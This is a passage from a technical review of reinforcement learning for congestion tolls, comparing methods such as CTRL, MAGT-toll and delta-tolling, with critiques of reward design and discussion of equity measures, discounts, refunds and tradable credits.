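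The CTRL agent offers each driver three routes: the shortest, the one with the fewest traffic lights and the one with the fewest expected vehicles. It evaluates each price using all three routes together, because a price of 5 attracts drivers if the alternatives cost 8 but deters them if the alternatives cost 2.

Wang and colleagues claim to prove that maximising distance is equivalent to minimising delay. If a vehicle travels a distance R during a time step of length Δt, it could have covered that distance in R / v at the maximum speed v. Its delay in that step is therefore

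Δt − R / v

Adding this up over all vehicles and all steps gives

total delay = total travel time − total distance / v

The proof then treats the first term on the right as a constant, so that more distance always means less delay. But that term is constant only if the number of vehicles on the network doesn't depend on the tolls. Cars leave the network when they finish their trips, and better tolls make them finish sooner. The proof therefore assumes that tolls cannot change total travel time, even though they are meant to reduce it.

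Delay differs from travel time in a second way. The formula compares each trip with free-flowing traffic on the road the driver took, so a long detour on an empty road counts as no delay. The table shows four possible trips between the same two places, with a maximum speed of 60 km/h, as in the simulations.

| Trip | Travel time | Delay | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km at 30 km/h | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 |
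| 25 km at 60 km/h | 25 minutes | 0 minutes | 25 |
| 10 km at 60 km/h | 10 minutes | 0 minutes | 10 |
| 25 km at 50 km/h | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 |

When the direct road is congested, the 25 km detour at full speed scores better on both delay and distance, although it takes five minutes longer. The claimed equivalence also fails when the direct road is clear, because the detour at 50 km/h earns two and a half times the reward of the direct trip despite having more delay and taking three times as long. If every car arrives before the episode ends, the total reward is the combined length of all the routes driven, and the agent would maximise it by sending everyone the long way round. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is an ontological error, much like using average speed to measure how short commutes are.

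In the study's results, a higher distance reward did not always come with a shorter travel time. In Hangzhou, a simple toll formula had the lowest distance reward of the eight methods tested, lower even than having no tolls. Yet 29% more vehicles reached their destinations than with no tolls, and their average travel time was 36% shorter. The reward was probably low because vehicles stop adding distance once they arrive. In Porto, delta-tolling and MARL-eGCN had almost identical distance rewards, but average travel times of 559 and 643 seconds.

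CTRL nevertheless had the shortest average travel times of any method. It could choose among only three routes for each trip, always including the shortest, so it had little opportunity to create long detours. The networks were also congested, and when many cars are still driving at the end, distance mostly reflects their speed. A larger choice of routes or lighter traffic would make the reward riskier. The reward that Pandey and colleagues used in Texas, the negative of the number of vehicles on the network, has neither problem. It would score the first two trips in the table as −20 and −25.

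### The three-city comparison

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on three hours of simulated traffic in CityFlow, a microscopic simulator. The Hangzhou network is a grid of 16 junctions, while Manhattan's has 48 junctions and Porto's has 70. The traffic comes from camera and taxi data, but Wang and colleagues added congestion on long routes by hand to make the effects easier to see. The table gives the number of vehicles that arrived and their average travel time in seconds.

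| Method | Hangzhou arrivals | Hangzhou time | Manhattan arrivals | Manhattan time | Porto arrivals | Porto time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original routes, no tolls | 1,874 | 1,235 | 2,324 | 1,337 | 3,849 | 735 |
| Random routes | 2,406 | 788 | 2,683 | 1,157 | 4,044 | 631 |
| Fixed formula | 2,420 | 786 | 2,736 | 1,130 | 4,051 | 628 |
| Delta-tolling | 2,956 | 902 | 2,860 | 1,173 | 4,262 | 559 |
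| MARL-eGCN | 2,461 | 1,010 | 2,708 | 1,143 | 4,069 | 643 |
| CTRL | 3,053 | 686 | 2,926 | 908 | 4,262 | 494 |

The fixed formula charges nothing on a road with fewer than five vehicles, then raises the toll linearly to its maximum at twelve. It beat MARL-eGCN on average travel time in all three cities. The margins in Manhattan and Porto were only 1% and 2%, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so only the Hangzhou gap is clearly large. Wang and colleagues also ran MARL-eGCN with each city as a single zone, although Qiu and colleagues had designed it to divide a city among agents.

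Assigning drivers to random routes did nearly as well as the formula. In Hangzhou, it achieved four fifths of CTRL's reduction in travel time. Vehicles in the no-toll case stay on the routes in the input data even when those routes are jammed, so almost any method of spreading them out looks good by comparison. CTRL's advantage over random routes is a better measure of what its prices achieve. That advantage is 13% in Hangzhou and 22% in the other two cities.

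Wang and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each road, with the same observations and reward as CTRL. These agents produced longer average travel times than random routes in every city, so the distance reward alone doesn't explain CTRL's advantage. Pricing whole routes gave CTRL much more control because of how the simulated drivers behave.

These drivers choose the cheapest of their three routes and ignore travel time. If the prices are 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01, everyone making that trip takes the first route until prices change half an hour later. CTRL can therefore direct all of them to one route by making it slightly cheaper than the other two, and it never has to learn how much a driver will pay to save ten minutes.

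Delta-tolling is the method worst affected by this assumption, because it charges only for delay and relies on drivers to account for the basic driving time themselves. Suppose one route takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute of delay, and another takes 20 minutes with no delay. Delta-tolling makes the second route free, so drivers who look only at the price would take it and lose nine minutes. CTRL can learn to charge more for the longer route, which delta-tolling's formula doesn't allow.

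The travel times are also hard to compare because they include only vehicles that arrived, so a car stuck in a jam for the full three hours doesn't affect the average. In Hangzhou, delta-tolling brought 550 more vehicles to their destinations than random routes did, and its average travel time was 114 seconds longer. If the other 2,406 vehicles took equally long under both methods, an average of about 23 minutes for the extra vehicles would explain the whole difference, and delta-tolling may not have slowed anyone down.

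By the same calculation, extra arrivals can't explain why MARL-eGCN had a longer average travel time than the fixed formula in Hangzhou. It had only 41 more arrivals, and each would have had to take almost four hours in a simulation that lasted three. The fairest comparison is between CTRL and delta-tolling in Porto, because both had 4,262 arrivals. CTRL's average was 12% shorter, though the two groups of vehicles may not have been the same.

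### What counts as a fair price

Wang and colleagues describe CTRL's prices as fair in that no price can exceed 10 and no journey has route prices much higher or lower than those of other journeys. As evidence, they compare price charts for CTRL with and without the part that considers competing routes together. Without it, prices were more extreme and sometimes almost equal for two routes between the same places. They don't give a numerical measure of fairness.

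This definition doesn't account for differences between the drivers who pay. All the simulated drivers are identical, so the study can't compare rich and poor. If every journey had a similar price, a driver with no bus service would pay about as much as one who lives beside a railway station. The agent also controls only the more congested journeys. Other vehicles keep their original routes, so the comparison of prices excludes them.

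The reward doesn't discourage unnecessary charges either. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 send these drivers to the same routes as prices of 8, 9 and 10, so both sets earn the same reward. But the second set costs each driver 8 units more. In the Chicago simulation, Seo added a small penalty on the square of each toll, which removes charges that don't affect traffic.

A measure of fairness can improve while travel times get worse. In *Adaptive Pricing and Learning in the Multi-Market Routing Problem*, Koohy, Yazdanpanah and colleagues trained toll agents that each maximise the profit of one route, on an abstract set of routes instead of a city map. The Gini index was 0.14 with 500 travellers and 0.13 with 1,000. The outcome with 1,000 was slightly more equal because almost everyone was stuck, and average travel time was 65 times as long.

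Charging by route would also be difficult in practice. Two cars on the same street could owe different amounts, so the authority would need to know each driver's origin and destination, which a gantry can't detect. Jalota and colleagues consider fully dynamic tolls largely infeasible in real schemes, even when the authority charges by road.

### A fairer test in Jinan and Hangzhou

*MAGT-toll* (Lu, Hong and Wang, 2024) avoids both weaknesses of the three-city comparison. Its simulated drivers choose the route with the lowest combined cost of time and tolls, and its average travel time includes vehicles still on the road when the simulation ends. Lu, Hong and Wang trained the agents on nine demand patterns and tested them on newly generated traffic, with five training runs for each learning method.

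Each tolled road has its own agent, which observes recent arrivals and the current queue on that road. Every 20 minutes it sets a toll of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units, because Lu and colleagues expect drivers to understand a few round prices more easily than a continuous range. One unit is worth 15 seconds of travel to a driver, so the lowest and highest tolls differ by the equivalent of two minutes. The reward is the negative of the average queue length on the agent's own road. In Jinan, 28 of the 62 roads have no toll and therefore no agent, so queues there don't lower any agent's reward. This is a scope error, but any harm it caused would show up in the travel times used to compare the methods.

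Lu and colleagues included a simple rule for comparison. It ranks the roads by traffic at the end of each interval and sets a toll of 10 units on roughly the busiest fifth, 8 on the next fifth, and so on. The table shows average travel time in seconds across low, medium and high demand.

| Network | No tolls | Ranking rule | MARL-eGCN | MAGT-toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan | 1,440 | 1,224 | 1,191 | 1,175 |
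| Hangzhou | 1,325 | 1,253 | 1,253 | 1,242 |

The rule achieved 82% of MAGT-toll's time saving in Jinan and 88% in Hangzhou, where it tied with MARL-eGCN. It needed no training, and it did this despite an obvious flaw, as it charges the highest toll on a fifth of the roads even when the whole city is quiet. A slightly better rule might close more of the gap. As on the Texas express lanes, most of the benefit came from charging more where traffic was heavy, and learning added a few per cent.

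MAGT-toll reduced travel time in Jinan by 24% at low demand and 26% at medium demand, but by only 11% at high demand, when diverting drivers helps less because the other roads are full too.

### Newer work and the missing response

Several recent studies apply reinforcement learning to related problems. *Joint Control of Traffic Signal and Tolling on Parallel Roads* combines tolls on an expressway with traffic signals on the streets beside it, and *Learning to Incentivise* (2026) pays drivers to change routes instead of charging them. Seo's Chicago tolls, computed from gradients instead of by reinforcement learning, apply mostly in and around the congested centre, much like perimeter control, which limits traffic entering a busy area. None of these studies compares a learning agent that tolls a whole city with carefully tuned flat tolls.

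As in the delta-tolling tests, tolls in the simulators for Singapore, Jinan and the three-city comparison can change only drivers' routes. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) attributes the success of real road pricing mainly to lower demand, and notes that it depends heavily on public transport. An agent trained with a fixed number of trips cannot learn when a higher toll would lead drivers to take the train instead, so its best prices may be wrong for a city where many drivers would switch.

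## Many learners on one network: toll agents and drivers who adapt

Real commuters can leave home earlier or later to avoid a toll, and they change their habits after a few bad commutes. Sato, Seo and Fuse (2022), in *Dynamic network congestion pricing based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained toll agents on simulated drivers who do both.

Learning to set tolls is harder when drivers and other toll agents adapt. A toll that cleared a queue last week may fail this week because drivers have adjusted to it or because another agent has changed the price of a nearby road. RL researchers call this non-stationarity. Vermeulen, Siebes and Velegrakis (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for road pricing*, identified 19 works on the subject and found that not all of them fully account for the known remedies.

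### A toll for each bottleneck and time slot

In the model of Sato and colleagues, a queue forms when cars reach a bottleneck faster than it can let them through, and the wait is the length of the queue divided by the capacity. If 50 cars a minute arrive at a bottleneck with a capacity of 40, the queue reaches 200 cars after 20 minutes, and the next driver waits five minutes. These are point queues, which take up no road space, so they never spill back onto the roads upstream.

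All drivers want to arrive at the same time. The cost of a trip, measured in units of travel time, is

cost = tolls + travel time + 0.45 · time early + 1.2 · time late

so arriving 20 minutes early is as bad as waiting for nine. Each day, drivers choose a route and a departure time with a logit model based on the previous day's costs. They keep their old choice if switching would save too little.

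The agent adjusts the toll separately for each bottleneck and time slot. It observes how far arrivals exceed capacity, how long the wait is, and how the toll compares with the bottleneck's average, then raises or lowers the toll by a limited amount.

Sato and colleagues tested the method on the Sioux Falls network, where four of the tolled links have queues. With 250 time slots, those links alone need 1,000 tolls a day. Separate decisions spare the agent from having to choose all of them at once, but they also create a risk that one decision will undo another. The reward is meant to prevent this:

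r = −(w / w₀ + average of w̄ / w₀ over all tolled bottlenecks)

Here w is the wait in the agent's own time slot, w̄ is a bottleneck's average wait over the day, and w₀ is its typical wait before tolls. The first term is local, and the second is the same for all decisions.

### Moving the queue next door

In this example, two parallel roads have one bottleneck each, A and B, with a single time slot and a ten-minute wait at each before tolls. The agent at A can send drivers to B by raising its toll. The table compares a purely local reward with the shared version.

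| | Wait at A | Wait at B | Local reward at A | Reward at A with shared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tolls | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Higher toll at A | 4 minutes | 18 minutes | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Higher toll at A, smaller capacity at B | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | −0.4 | −2.1 |

The local reward is greater with the higher toll in both cases, even though the average of the two waits rises. Adding the shared term reverses this only in the second case. The agent's own wait counts in both terms and has a total weight of 1.5, while the wait at B has a weight of 0.5. Moving the queue therefore lowers the agent's reward only if the wait at B rises by more than three times the fall at A. With four tolled bottlenecks, the rise elsewhere would have to be more than five times the fall at A.

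The shared term also leaves out roads without tolls. In the Sioux Falls test, queues on three untolled links (49, 52 and 61) don't affect any reward. If B had no toll, the shared term would contain only the wait at A, and the higher toll would improve A's reward from −2.0 to −0.8. The shared term would then make moving the queue more attractive. This is another scope error, and a city could fix it by measuring waits on untolled roads and including them in the average.

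In the experiment, the trained agents steadily reduced total travel time over about 40 simulated days. Any queues they moved to the untolled links did not cancel out the gains, but such queues might do so on a network with more traffic on its untolled roads.

### Tolls that drift upward

The reward has a second weakness. Where there is no queue, the local term is zero, its best possible value, whatever the toll. An agent that has just raised the toll therefore gets a high reward and may learn to raise it again. On the Sioux Falls network, the toll could change by up to 1.5 units a day, so it could rise by almost 60 units in 40 days.

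As in the earlier bottleneck model, the best toll leaves no queue. But if a toll worth 12 minutes removes the wait, a toll worth 20 minutes would too, and both would earn the same reward for the local wait. The higher toll may leave the bottleneck partly empty and push drivers into less convenient time slots, but the reward doesn't penalize early or late arrivals.

Sato and colleagues deal with this by switching learning off in any time slot where the average wait across that slot and its neighbours is close to zero. The toll then stays fixed until a queue returns. This prevents further drift and saves computation, but it doesn't lower a toll that is already too high. A penalty on the size of the toll, like the one Seo used in the Chicago simulation, would reward the agent for lowering it.

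### Four methods on parallel roads

Sato and colleagues compared their method with others on a smaller network, where three parallel routes, each with one bottleneck, connected the same two places.

| Method | How it sets tolls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | Separate decisions with a shared reward term | Waits fell |
| Centralised | One agent sets all the tolls | Waits did not fall |
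| Fully separate | Separate decisions with local rewards | Waits did not fall |
| Q-learning | Separate decisions with a shared reward term | Waits fell almost to zero, then oscillated |

Q-learning, a simpler form of RL, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. It could change tolls only in fixed steps and did not switch off when queues disappeared. Sato and colleagues suggest that these two limitations made waits oscillate.

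The fully separate version failed, which supports using a shared reward. The centralised agent's failure is weaker evidence against central control, because that agent had to build each day's tolls from a few straight lines. Sato and colleagues blame this restriction, so a central agent with more flexible tolls might do better. The Q-learning test used a different model of how drivers adapt and changed tolls only after traffic had settled, so the speeds of the two methods can't be compared.

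### Years of practice

Sato and colleagues trained their method on the Sioux Falls network for 15 cycles of 40 days. This came to 600 simulated days, or more than two years of weekdays, and they repeated the training ten times. On the parallel roads, they trained their method for 1,200 days and Q-learning for 30 cycles of 1,000 days, or about 115 years of weekdays.

Even the shortest of these would be hard to reproduce in a real city. Each cycle starts with no tolls and settled traffic, so the city would have to remove its tolls 15 times and wait for commuters to return to their old habits. Real drivers would also remember the experiments, whereas the simulated ones base their choices only on the day before. Training in a simulator avoids these problems, but Sato and colleagues tested the agents only on the same kind of simulated drivers they were trained on.

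An earlier experiment used people as the drivers. Sato, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of reinforcement learning-based dynamic congestion pricing method using laboratory experiments*, ran three sessions with 33 to 40 participants each. The toll agents had trained in simulation and continued to learn during the sessions. Participants chose when to leave for work on 102 simulated days, with 30 seconds for each choice, and earned slightly more if their travel costs were low. Tolls at the single bottleneck changed every seven days.

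In the first session, tolls rose far too high. The toll included a component designed to steady the simulated drivers, and participants behaved so differently from those drivers that the component took unsuitable values. The researchers removed it and left the first session out of their analysis.

In the second session, departure times spread out and the combined cost of delay and of arriving early or late fell. In the third, the average toll ended up about twice as high as in the second, but the combined cost did not improve markedly. Participants' own costs, including tolls, tended to rise. Some participants seemed to care more about arriving on time than about their total cost, perhaps because they had little time to think. No session ran without tolls, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In the second session, departure times spread out most around day 40, when the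 researchers think participants began to discover better times to leave.

### Roads that choose their own direction

Other kinds of traffic control also need to discourage agents from moving congestion elsewhere. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (Araab, Ahmadi and Basiri, 2026) simulates a grid of 60 roads, each with its own controller. Every ten minutes, the controller sets the road's speed limits and decides how many lanes run in each direction, which can make the road one-way.

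A road's own reward is a credit for each trip completed on it minus the delay there. If the controller closes one direction, traffic moves to other roads and takes its delay with it. The road's own score can therefore rise while the network gets worse. Araab and colleagues designed the reward to prevent this:

reward = 0 · own score + 0.3 · neighbours' average + 0.7 · network average

The road's own score still counts slightly because it is part of the network average. For a road with six neighbours, its weight is 0.7 / 60, or about 0.012, while each neighbour's score has a weight of 0.3 / 6 + 0.7 / 60, or about 0.062. A controller that moves delay to a neighbour therefore loses about five times as much reward as it gains.

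These weights are nearly the reverse of those used by Sato and colleagues. In their reward for four tolled bottlenecks, an agent's own wait counts five times as much as another's. Neither reward exactly matches the total for the network. A controller on the grid could score well by adding several hours to its own delay to save a neighbour one hour. Using only the network average would remove this distortion but make credit assignment harder, because the score depends on all 60 roads.

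Araab and colleagues supplemented the reward with a program outside the policy that accepts a closure only if drivers can still travel between every pair of junctions. This rule applies at every moment, including while lanes are emptying before they change direction, but it doesn't limit delay.

The trained policy made about two thirds of the roads one-way in the direction of the rush hour. It cut daily delay by 90% compared with fixed lanes and by 85% compared with a simple rule that balanced lanes but kept every road two-way. When restricted to two-way roads, the policy gained only about as much as the rule. Most of the benefit therefore came from being able to close a direction, which also makes the wrong reward dangerous. The experiments did not test a policy with a high own weight, so they don't show how much harm it would do. All the vehicles were automated and could respond to a closure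 immediately.

### Drivers who learn from their tolls

Drivers can be the reinforcement learners too. In *Learning System-Efficient Equilibria in Route Choice Using Tolls*, Ramos, da Silva and colleagues gave each simulated driver a Q-learning program that keeps an estimated cost for every route. After a trip, it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (travel time + toll)

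where α, the learning rate, is the weight on the latest trip. The driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimate but sometimes tries another one. The toll uses the same formula as delta-tolling, a multiple of the delay, but the driver pays it after the trip, when the delay is known.

The paper's example is a ten-driver version of the two-road network from the first section. One road always takes ten minutes, and the other takes one minute for each driver on it. If six drivers take the second road, each spends six minutes on it and pays a toll worth another six. A driver with a learning rate of 0.5 who expected a cost of 8 raises that estimate to 10. Without the toll, the estimate would fall to 7, making the road more attractive to that driver.

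Charging drivers after the trip avoids tolls based on old traffic. Suppose six drivers use the second road on the first day, ten on the second day and five on the third. Tolls based on the previous day would be 0, 6 and 10, so drivers would pay the most on the day with the least traffic. Tolls charged after the trip would be 6, 10 and 5. But drivers wouldn't know the price when they choose a route and would have to rely on experience.

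Ramos and colleagues proved that traffic approaches the best pattern in the long run as drivers experiment less and less. In simulations of 10,000 days on 13 networks, most of them artificial, average travel time came to a mean of 0.04% above the best possible, compared with about 10% without tolls. On the Sioux Falls network, the gap was only 1.3% without tolls, which left little to improve, and 0.5% with them. Delta-tolling did just as well on average, which suggests that charging after the trip made little difference once traffic had settled.

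The method assumes that drivers value time and money equally. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, removed this assumption by charging each driver a different toll. A driver gives money a weight η and time a weight 1 − η. The toll is

(marginal-cost toll + η · travel time) / η

and the perceived cost, apart from any refund, is then always the travel time plus the marginal-cost toll. For a trip of five minutes with a marginal-cost toll of 5, a driver with η = 0.5 pays 15, while one with η = 0.25 pays 25. Both perceive a cost of 10 and make the same choice.

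Drivers could pay less by pretending to care more about money. To discourage this, the program compares their choices with their stated preferences every 100 days and fines those whose choices don't match. It can also refund part of the tolls in equal shares to drivers making the same journey, so that the refund doesn't favour any route. With preferences spread evenly and no refunds, average travel time was 0.2% above the minimum, compared with 2% for the earlier method. The scheme would be intrusive on real roads, because the authority would need a record of each driver's preferences and route choices.

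### Automated cars that count the delay they cause

An automated car could take into account the delay it causes others without paying a toll. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025), cars learn routes from a reward that combines their own travel time with the extra time they cause others. To calculate that extra time, the program reruns the simulation without the car and compares everyone else's travel times.

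In a test with 22 vehicles and two routes, the best route for each driver was also the best for everyone. Automated cars that considered only their own travel time often failed to find it because they were all learning at once. With one algorithm, when the cars also counted the delay to others, their average trip fell from 64 to 59 seconds and human drivers' average trip fell from 70 to 52. On a network modelled on the town of Saint-Arnoult, with ten automated cars among 111 vehicles, total travel time fell by five seconds out of 27,494, less than the reported variation between runs.

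A larger study gives clearer results. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany. After 300 days of human driving, 40% of the drivers switched to automated cars, which trained for 10,000 days. The reward was

r = −own travel time − β · delay caused to others

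The table shows how travel times changed from before the switch, with β = 0.1. Negative numbers mean shorter trips.

| Cars that count delay to others | Human drivers | Automated cars that count it | Other automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66% | – | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| All automated cars | +1.06% | −3.79% | – | −0.88% |
| The 40% with the most effect on traffic | +1.25% | −3.30% | −4.10% | −0.76% |
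| The 10% with the most effect on traffic | +1.50% | +0.18% | −4.21% | −0.61% |

Selfish automated cars gained partly at the expense of human drivers. Making the automated cars account for delay to others reduced the human drivers' loss by about a third. The automated cars' gain barely changed, and the change was much smaller than the variation between runs.

A β of 1 would correspond to the full marginal-cost toll, which in theory gives the best traffic pattern. But raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers only slightly and lengthened both automated cars' trips and the average trip overall. One possible reason is noise. Removing one car from a detailed simulation can slightly change hundreds of other trips, and a higher β gives the sum of those changes more influence over learning.

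The method also needs many extra simulations, 4.14 million for 414 automated cars and 10,000 training days. Applying it to only 40% of the cars reduced that number by about 40%, even counting the runs needed to find the cars with the most effect. But when only the 10% of cars with the most effect were trained to count delay to others, their trips became slightly longer while other automated cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Buyers would therefore have a reason to choose a car that ignores delay to others, unless a rule or a toll applied to everyone. The simulated human drivers also kept their old habits throughout training, whereas real drivers would probably respond to the new traffic.

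### Commuters who adapt at different speeds

Even if total travel time is low, people who adapt quickly may gain more than others. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies two groups of 100 commuters who start in different places, travel to the same destination and use Q-learning to choose their routes. The average learning rate stays at 0.2, but one group learns up to five times as fast as the other.

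In a small artificial network with a new shortcut, the two groups had similar travel times when they learned at the same rate. When one group learned faster, its trips took less time, and it kept that advantage through all 10,000 simulated steps. Total travel time was about the same in both cases.

Michailidis and colleagues also modelled the Amsterdam metro. If commuters always found their best routes, a proposed new link would lower total travel costs and reduce the gap between the two groups' average costs from 13.75 to 4.52. When commuters learned at different rates, some simulations never reached that outcome, and the slower learners still had longer trips.

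The study links fast learning to wealth, citing research that richer people explore more. However, the learning rate in the model is only the weight a commuter puts on the latest trip, and doesn't measure better information or more flexible working hours. The simulations also involved new routes instead of tolls. Frequent toll changes could similarly favour fast learners, since commuters would have to keep revising their choices. Michailidis and colleagues suggest introducing changes in stages to help people who adapt slowly. For a toll agent, that would mean changing prices less often, which would also give it fewer chances to learn.

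## Who pays: discounts, credits and incentives

Drivers with higher incomes, like fast learners, can gain at other people's expense while total travel time stays the same. The same toll is a bigger sacrifice for drivers with lower incomes.

Suppose a $4 toll lets drivers make a trip in 25 minutes in the express lane instead of 40 in the free lanes. A commuter who earns $80 an hour and values travel time at $40 an hour pays the toll, because the 15 minutes saved are worth $10. A commuter who earns $20 an hour and values travel time at $10 an hour normally stays in the free lanes, because the time saved is worth only $2.50. When being late would mean trouble at work, the lower-paid commuter pays too, but the toll takes 12 minutes' wages, compared with three for the higher-paid commuter.

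As in the two-road example, an agent that minimises total travel time ignores this difference. Converting time to money at each person's own rate would be worse for the second commuter, because the express lane would add $10 to the score when the first commuter uses it and only $2.50 when the second does. The agent would therefore favour the higher earner.

### Measures of equity

For n groups of equal size, with gains u and an average gain of ū, the Gini index is

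G = Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2 · n² · ū)

where the sum runs over all pairs of groups and counts each pair twice. The table applies it to three invented schemes, with gains in dollars a week.

| Scheme | Low income | Middle income | High income | Gini index | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 45 | 0.44 | 40 |
| B | −1 | 12 | 13 | 0.39 | 14 |
| C | 45 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 | −40 |

In scheme A, the pairs differ by 5, 35 and 40. Counting each difference twice gives 160, and dividing by 2 · 9 · 20 gives 0.44. Scheme B looks fairer because its index is lower, but its poorest group is worse off than with no scheme. Scheme C gives the poorest group the largest gain but has the same index as A, because the formula does not depend on which group receives which gain.

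The last column is the average gain of an advantaged group minus that of a disadvantaged one, which *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach* calls the accessibility gap. The gap distinguishes A from C, but it also improves from A to B.

The same study also uses the Theil coefficient, which splits inequality into a part within groups and a part between them, and the Atkinson index. The Atkinson index is the share of the total gain that a society would give up to have the rest divided equally, and it depends on how much that society dislikes inequality. With the study's main setting, the index for scheme A is 0.34. Neither measure can be calculated for scheme B, because both need the logarithm of each group's gain, and a loss has no logarithm.

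### Learned discounts on express lanes

Tiamiyu, Pandey and Bowens (2024), in *A Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Equitable Toll Design on Express Lanes*, trained agents to set discounts as well as tolls. They used the four simulated roads from the earlier Texas study, with tolls between 10 cents and $8. Their equity measure was the largest difference in average delay between any two groups of drivers with different values of time. They treated a low value of time as a sign of low income.

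The agents set two kinds of discount. In the restricted version, the discount is largest for drivers with the lowest value of time and falls linearly to zero for those with the highest, and the agent controls only the maximum. In the unrestricted version, the agent can give each group any discount up to a cap.

The project's goals were high revenue, short total travel time, high throughput and a small equity gap. Researchers usually study conflicts between goals like these by looking for the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Tiamiyu and colleagues trained agents on one goal at a time, with several discount caps, and compared the results. This method finds policies near the ends of the frontier but few of the compromises in between, so an operator can't tell how much the equity gap would shrink if it gave up a tenth of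 its revenue.

The table shows the best revenue on the LBJ lanes with unrestricted discounts, for three learning algorithms.

| Discount cap | SAC | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | $3,600 | $4,502 | $4,875 |
| 25% | $2,992 | $4,493 | $4,728 |
| 50% | $4,785 | $4,228 | $4,824 |
| 70% | $4,263 | $4,000 | $4,462 |

An agent with a higher discount cap can still choose to give no discount, so raising the cap can't lower the highest achievable revenue. Where revenue does fall as the cap rises, training didn't find the best policy. In some rows, the choice of algorithm also affected revenue more than the cap did, which makes it hard to say what discounts cost an operator.

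Agents that maximised revenue tended to give no discounts when discounts were optional. When Tiamiyu and colleagues made discounts mandatory, the SAC agent seems to have given larger ones to drivers with high values of time, who were the most likely to buy. The researchers infer this from the groups' travel times. If they are right, a rule meant to help poorer drivers subsidised richer ones because it required a discount without specifying who should get it.

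Agents trained to close the equity gap made travel times nearly the same for every group. A cap of 25% worked better than one of 50%, which drew so many drivers into the express lane that speeds there fell below the required minimum, slowing everyone down.

Tiamiyu and colleagues express the cost of equity as a "price of fairness", the share of revenue that the operator gives up. On LBJ, the fairest policy earned $386 and the comparison policy without discounts earned $4,502, so the price was

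(4,502 − 386) / 4,502 = 91.4%

Most of this loss probably comes from no longer jamming the free lanes, rather than from the equity goal. The $4,502 comes from tolls that maximise revenue, which on this road means jamming those lanes. In the earlier study, an agent that minimised travel time on LBJ, with no equity goal, also lost 95% of the revenue, although its tolls had a lower ceiling, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

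According to a poster attached to the report, the fairest tolls raised total travel time by 69% to 79% above the lowest achievable level. If that level is close to the 642 vehicle-hours in the earlier study, the fairest tolls led to about 1,100 vehicle-hours, compared with about 1,400 for tolls that maximise revenue. An agent whose reward depends only on the gap between groups would receive the same reward whether everyone lost four minutes or twelve.

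The poster also describes a discount that needs no learning. If each driver's toll is proportional to their value of time, all drivers face the same choice. Suppose a driver who values time at $30 an hour pays $6 and one who values it at $10 pays $2. Both will pay if the express lane saves more than 12 minutes. But an ordinary toll controls traffic by sorting drivers according to what they will pay, and this discount removes that sorting. In a model where drivers always take the cheaper option, they would all want to enter as soon as the time saved exceeded 12 minutes.

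The agents in these simulations also received a count of vehicles from each value-of-time group on every stretch of road, which loop detectors cannot provide. Real schemes use cruder methods, such as the I-10 express lanes' $25 credit and waived monthly fee for low-income drivers. Tiamiyu and colleagues recommend checking whether these drivers keep using the lanes after the credit runs out.

### Refunds by income

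An authority can also leave the toll unchanged and distribute the revenue afterwards. Route Fifty's *Can AI-powered Congestion Pricing Improve Transportation Equity?* describes such a proposal by Devansh Jalota, Marco Pavone and others at Stanford University. It aims to leave nobody worse off than before the toll, counting the value of time saved, and to give more money back to poorer drivers than to richer ones, with some of the wealthiest getting nothing.

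In the two-road example from the first section, a $10 toll on the faster road left drivers who value an hour at $40 better off by $10, and those who value it at $10 no better off. The toll raises an average of $5 per driver, so refunding the revenue could make both groups better off.

| Use of the revenue | Gain, $40 group | Gain, $10 group | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority keeps it | $10 | $0 | 0.50 |
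| Equal refund of $5 each | $15 | $5 | 0.25 |
| Refund of $10 to the $10 group only | $10 | $10 | 0 |

Traffic is the same in all three rows because the refund doesn't depend on which road a driver takes. If the authority paid $10 only to drivers who used the slower road, a driver from the $40 group who took the faster road would save time worth $20, pay a $10 toll and miss a $10 refund. The two roads would then be equally attractive to this driver, and traffic could move away from the best split. An authority that wants to compensate people for taking slower routes has to count the compensation as part of the toll.

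Refunds also require good information about drivers. According to Route Fifty, each city would need its own pricing scheme and model of how drivers behave, and Jalota expects machine learning to help calibrate these models. Cities could then use machine learning to estimate what drivers want, and a published formula to decide who gets refunds.

The record of returning pricing revenue to the public is discouraging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Day-to-day Dynamic Tolling in Tradable Credit Schemes* (Wu, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of carbon pricing in which governments used 70% of emissions trading revenue and 56% of carbon tax revenue for purposes other than direct rebates. Running a compensation programme also uses up some of the money, the effect on each person is hard to work out, and people who expect to lose have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

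### Credits that travellers can trade

A tradable credit scheme builds the refund into the charge. Wu and colleagues simulated 7,500 commuters who either take public transport or drive. Drivers can change their departure time. Everyone receives free credits at the same steady rate. Credits expire after 12 hours to discourage hoarding, so an account never holds more than 1.94 credits.

Driving costs credits, and the charge follows a bell curve over the morning. If the charge peaks at 3.65 credits and a credit costs $1.15, a driver who leaves at the peak with a full account of 1.94 credits has to buy 1.71 more for about $1.97. Someone who takes the train can sell a full account for $2.23.

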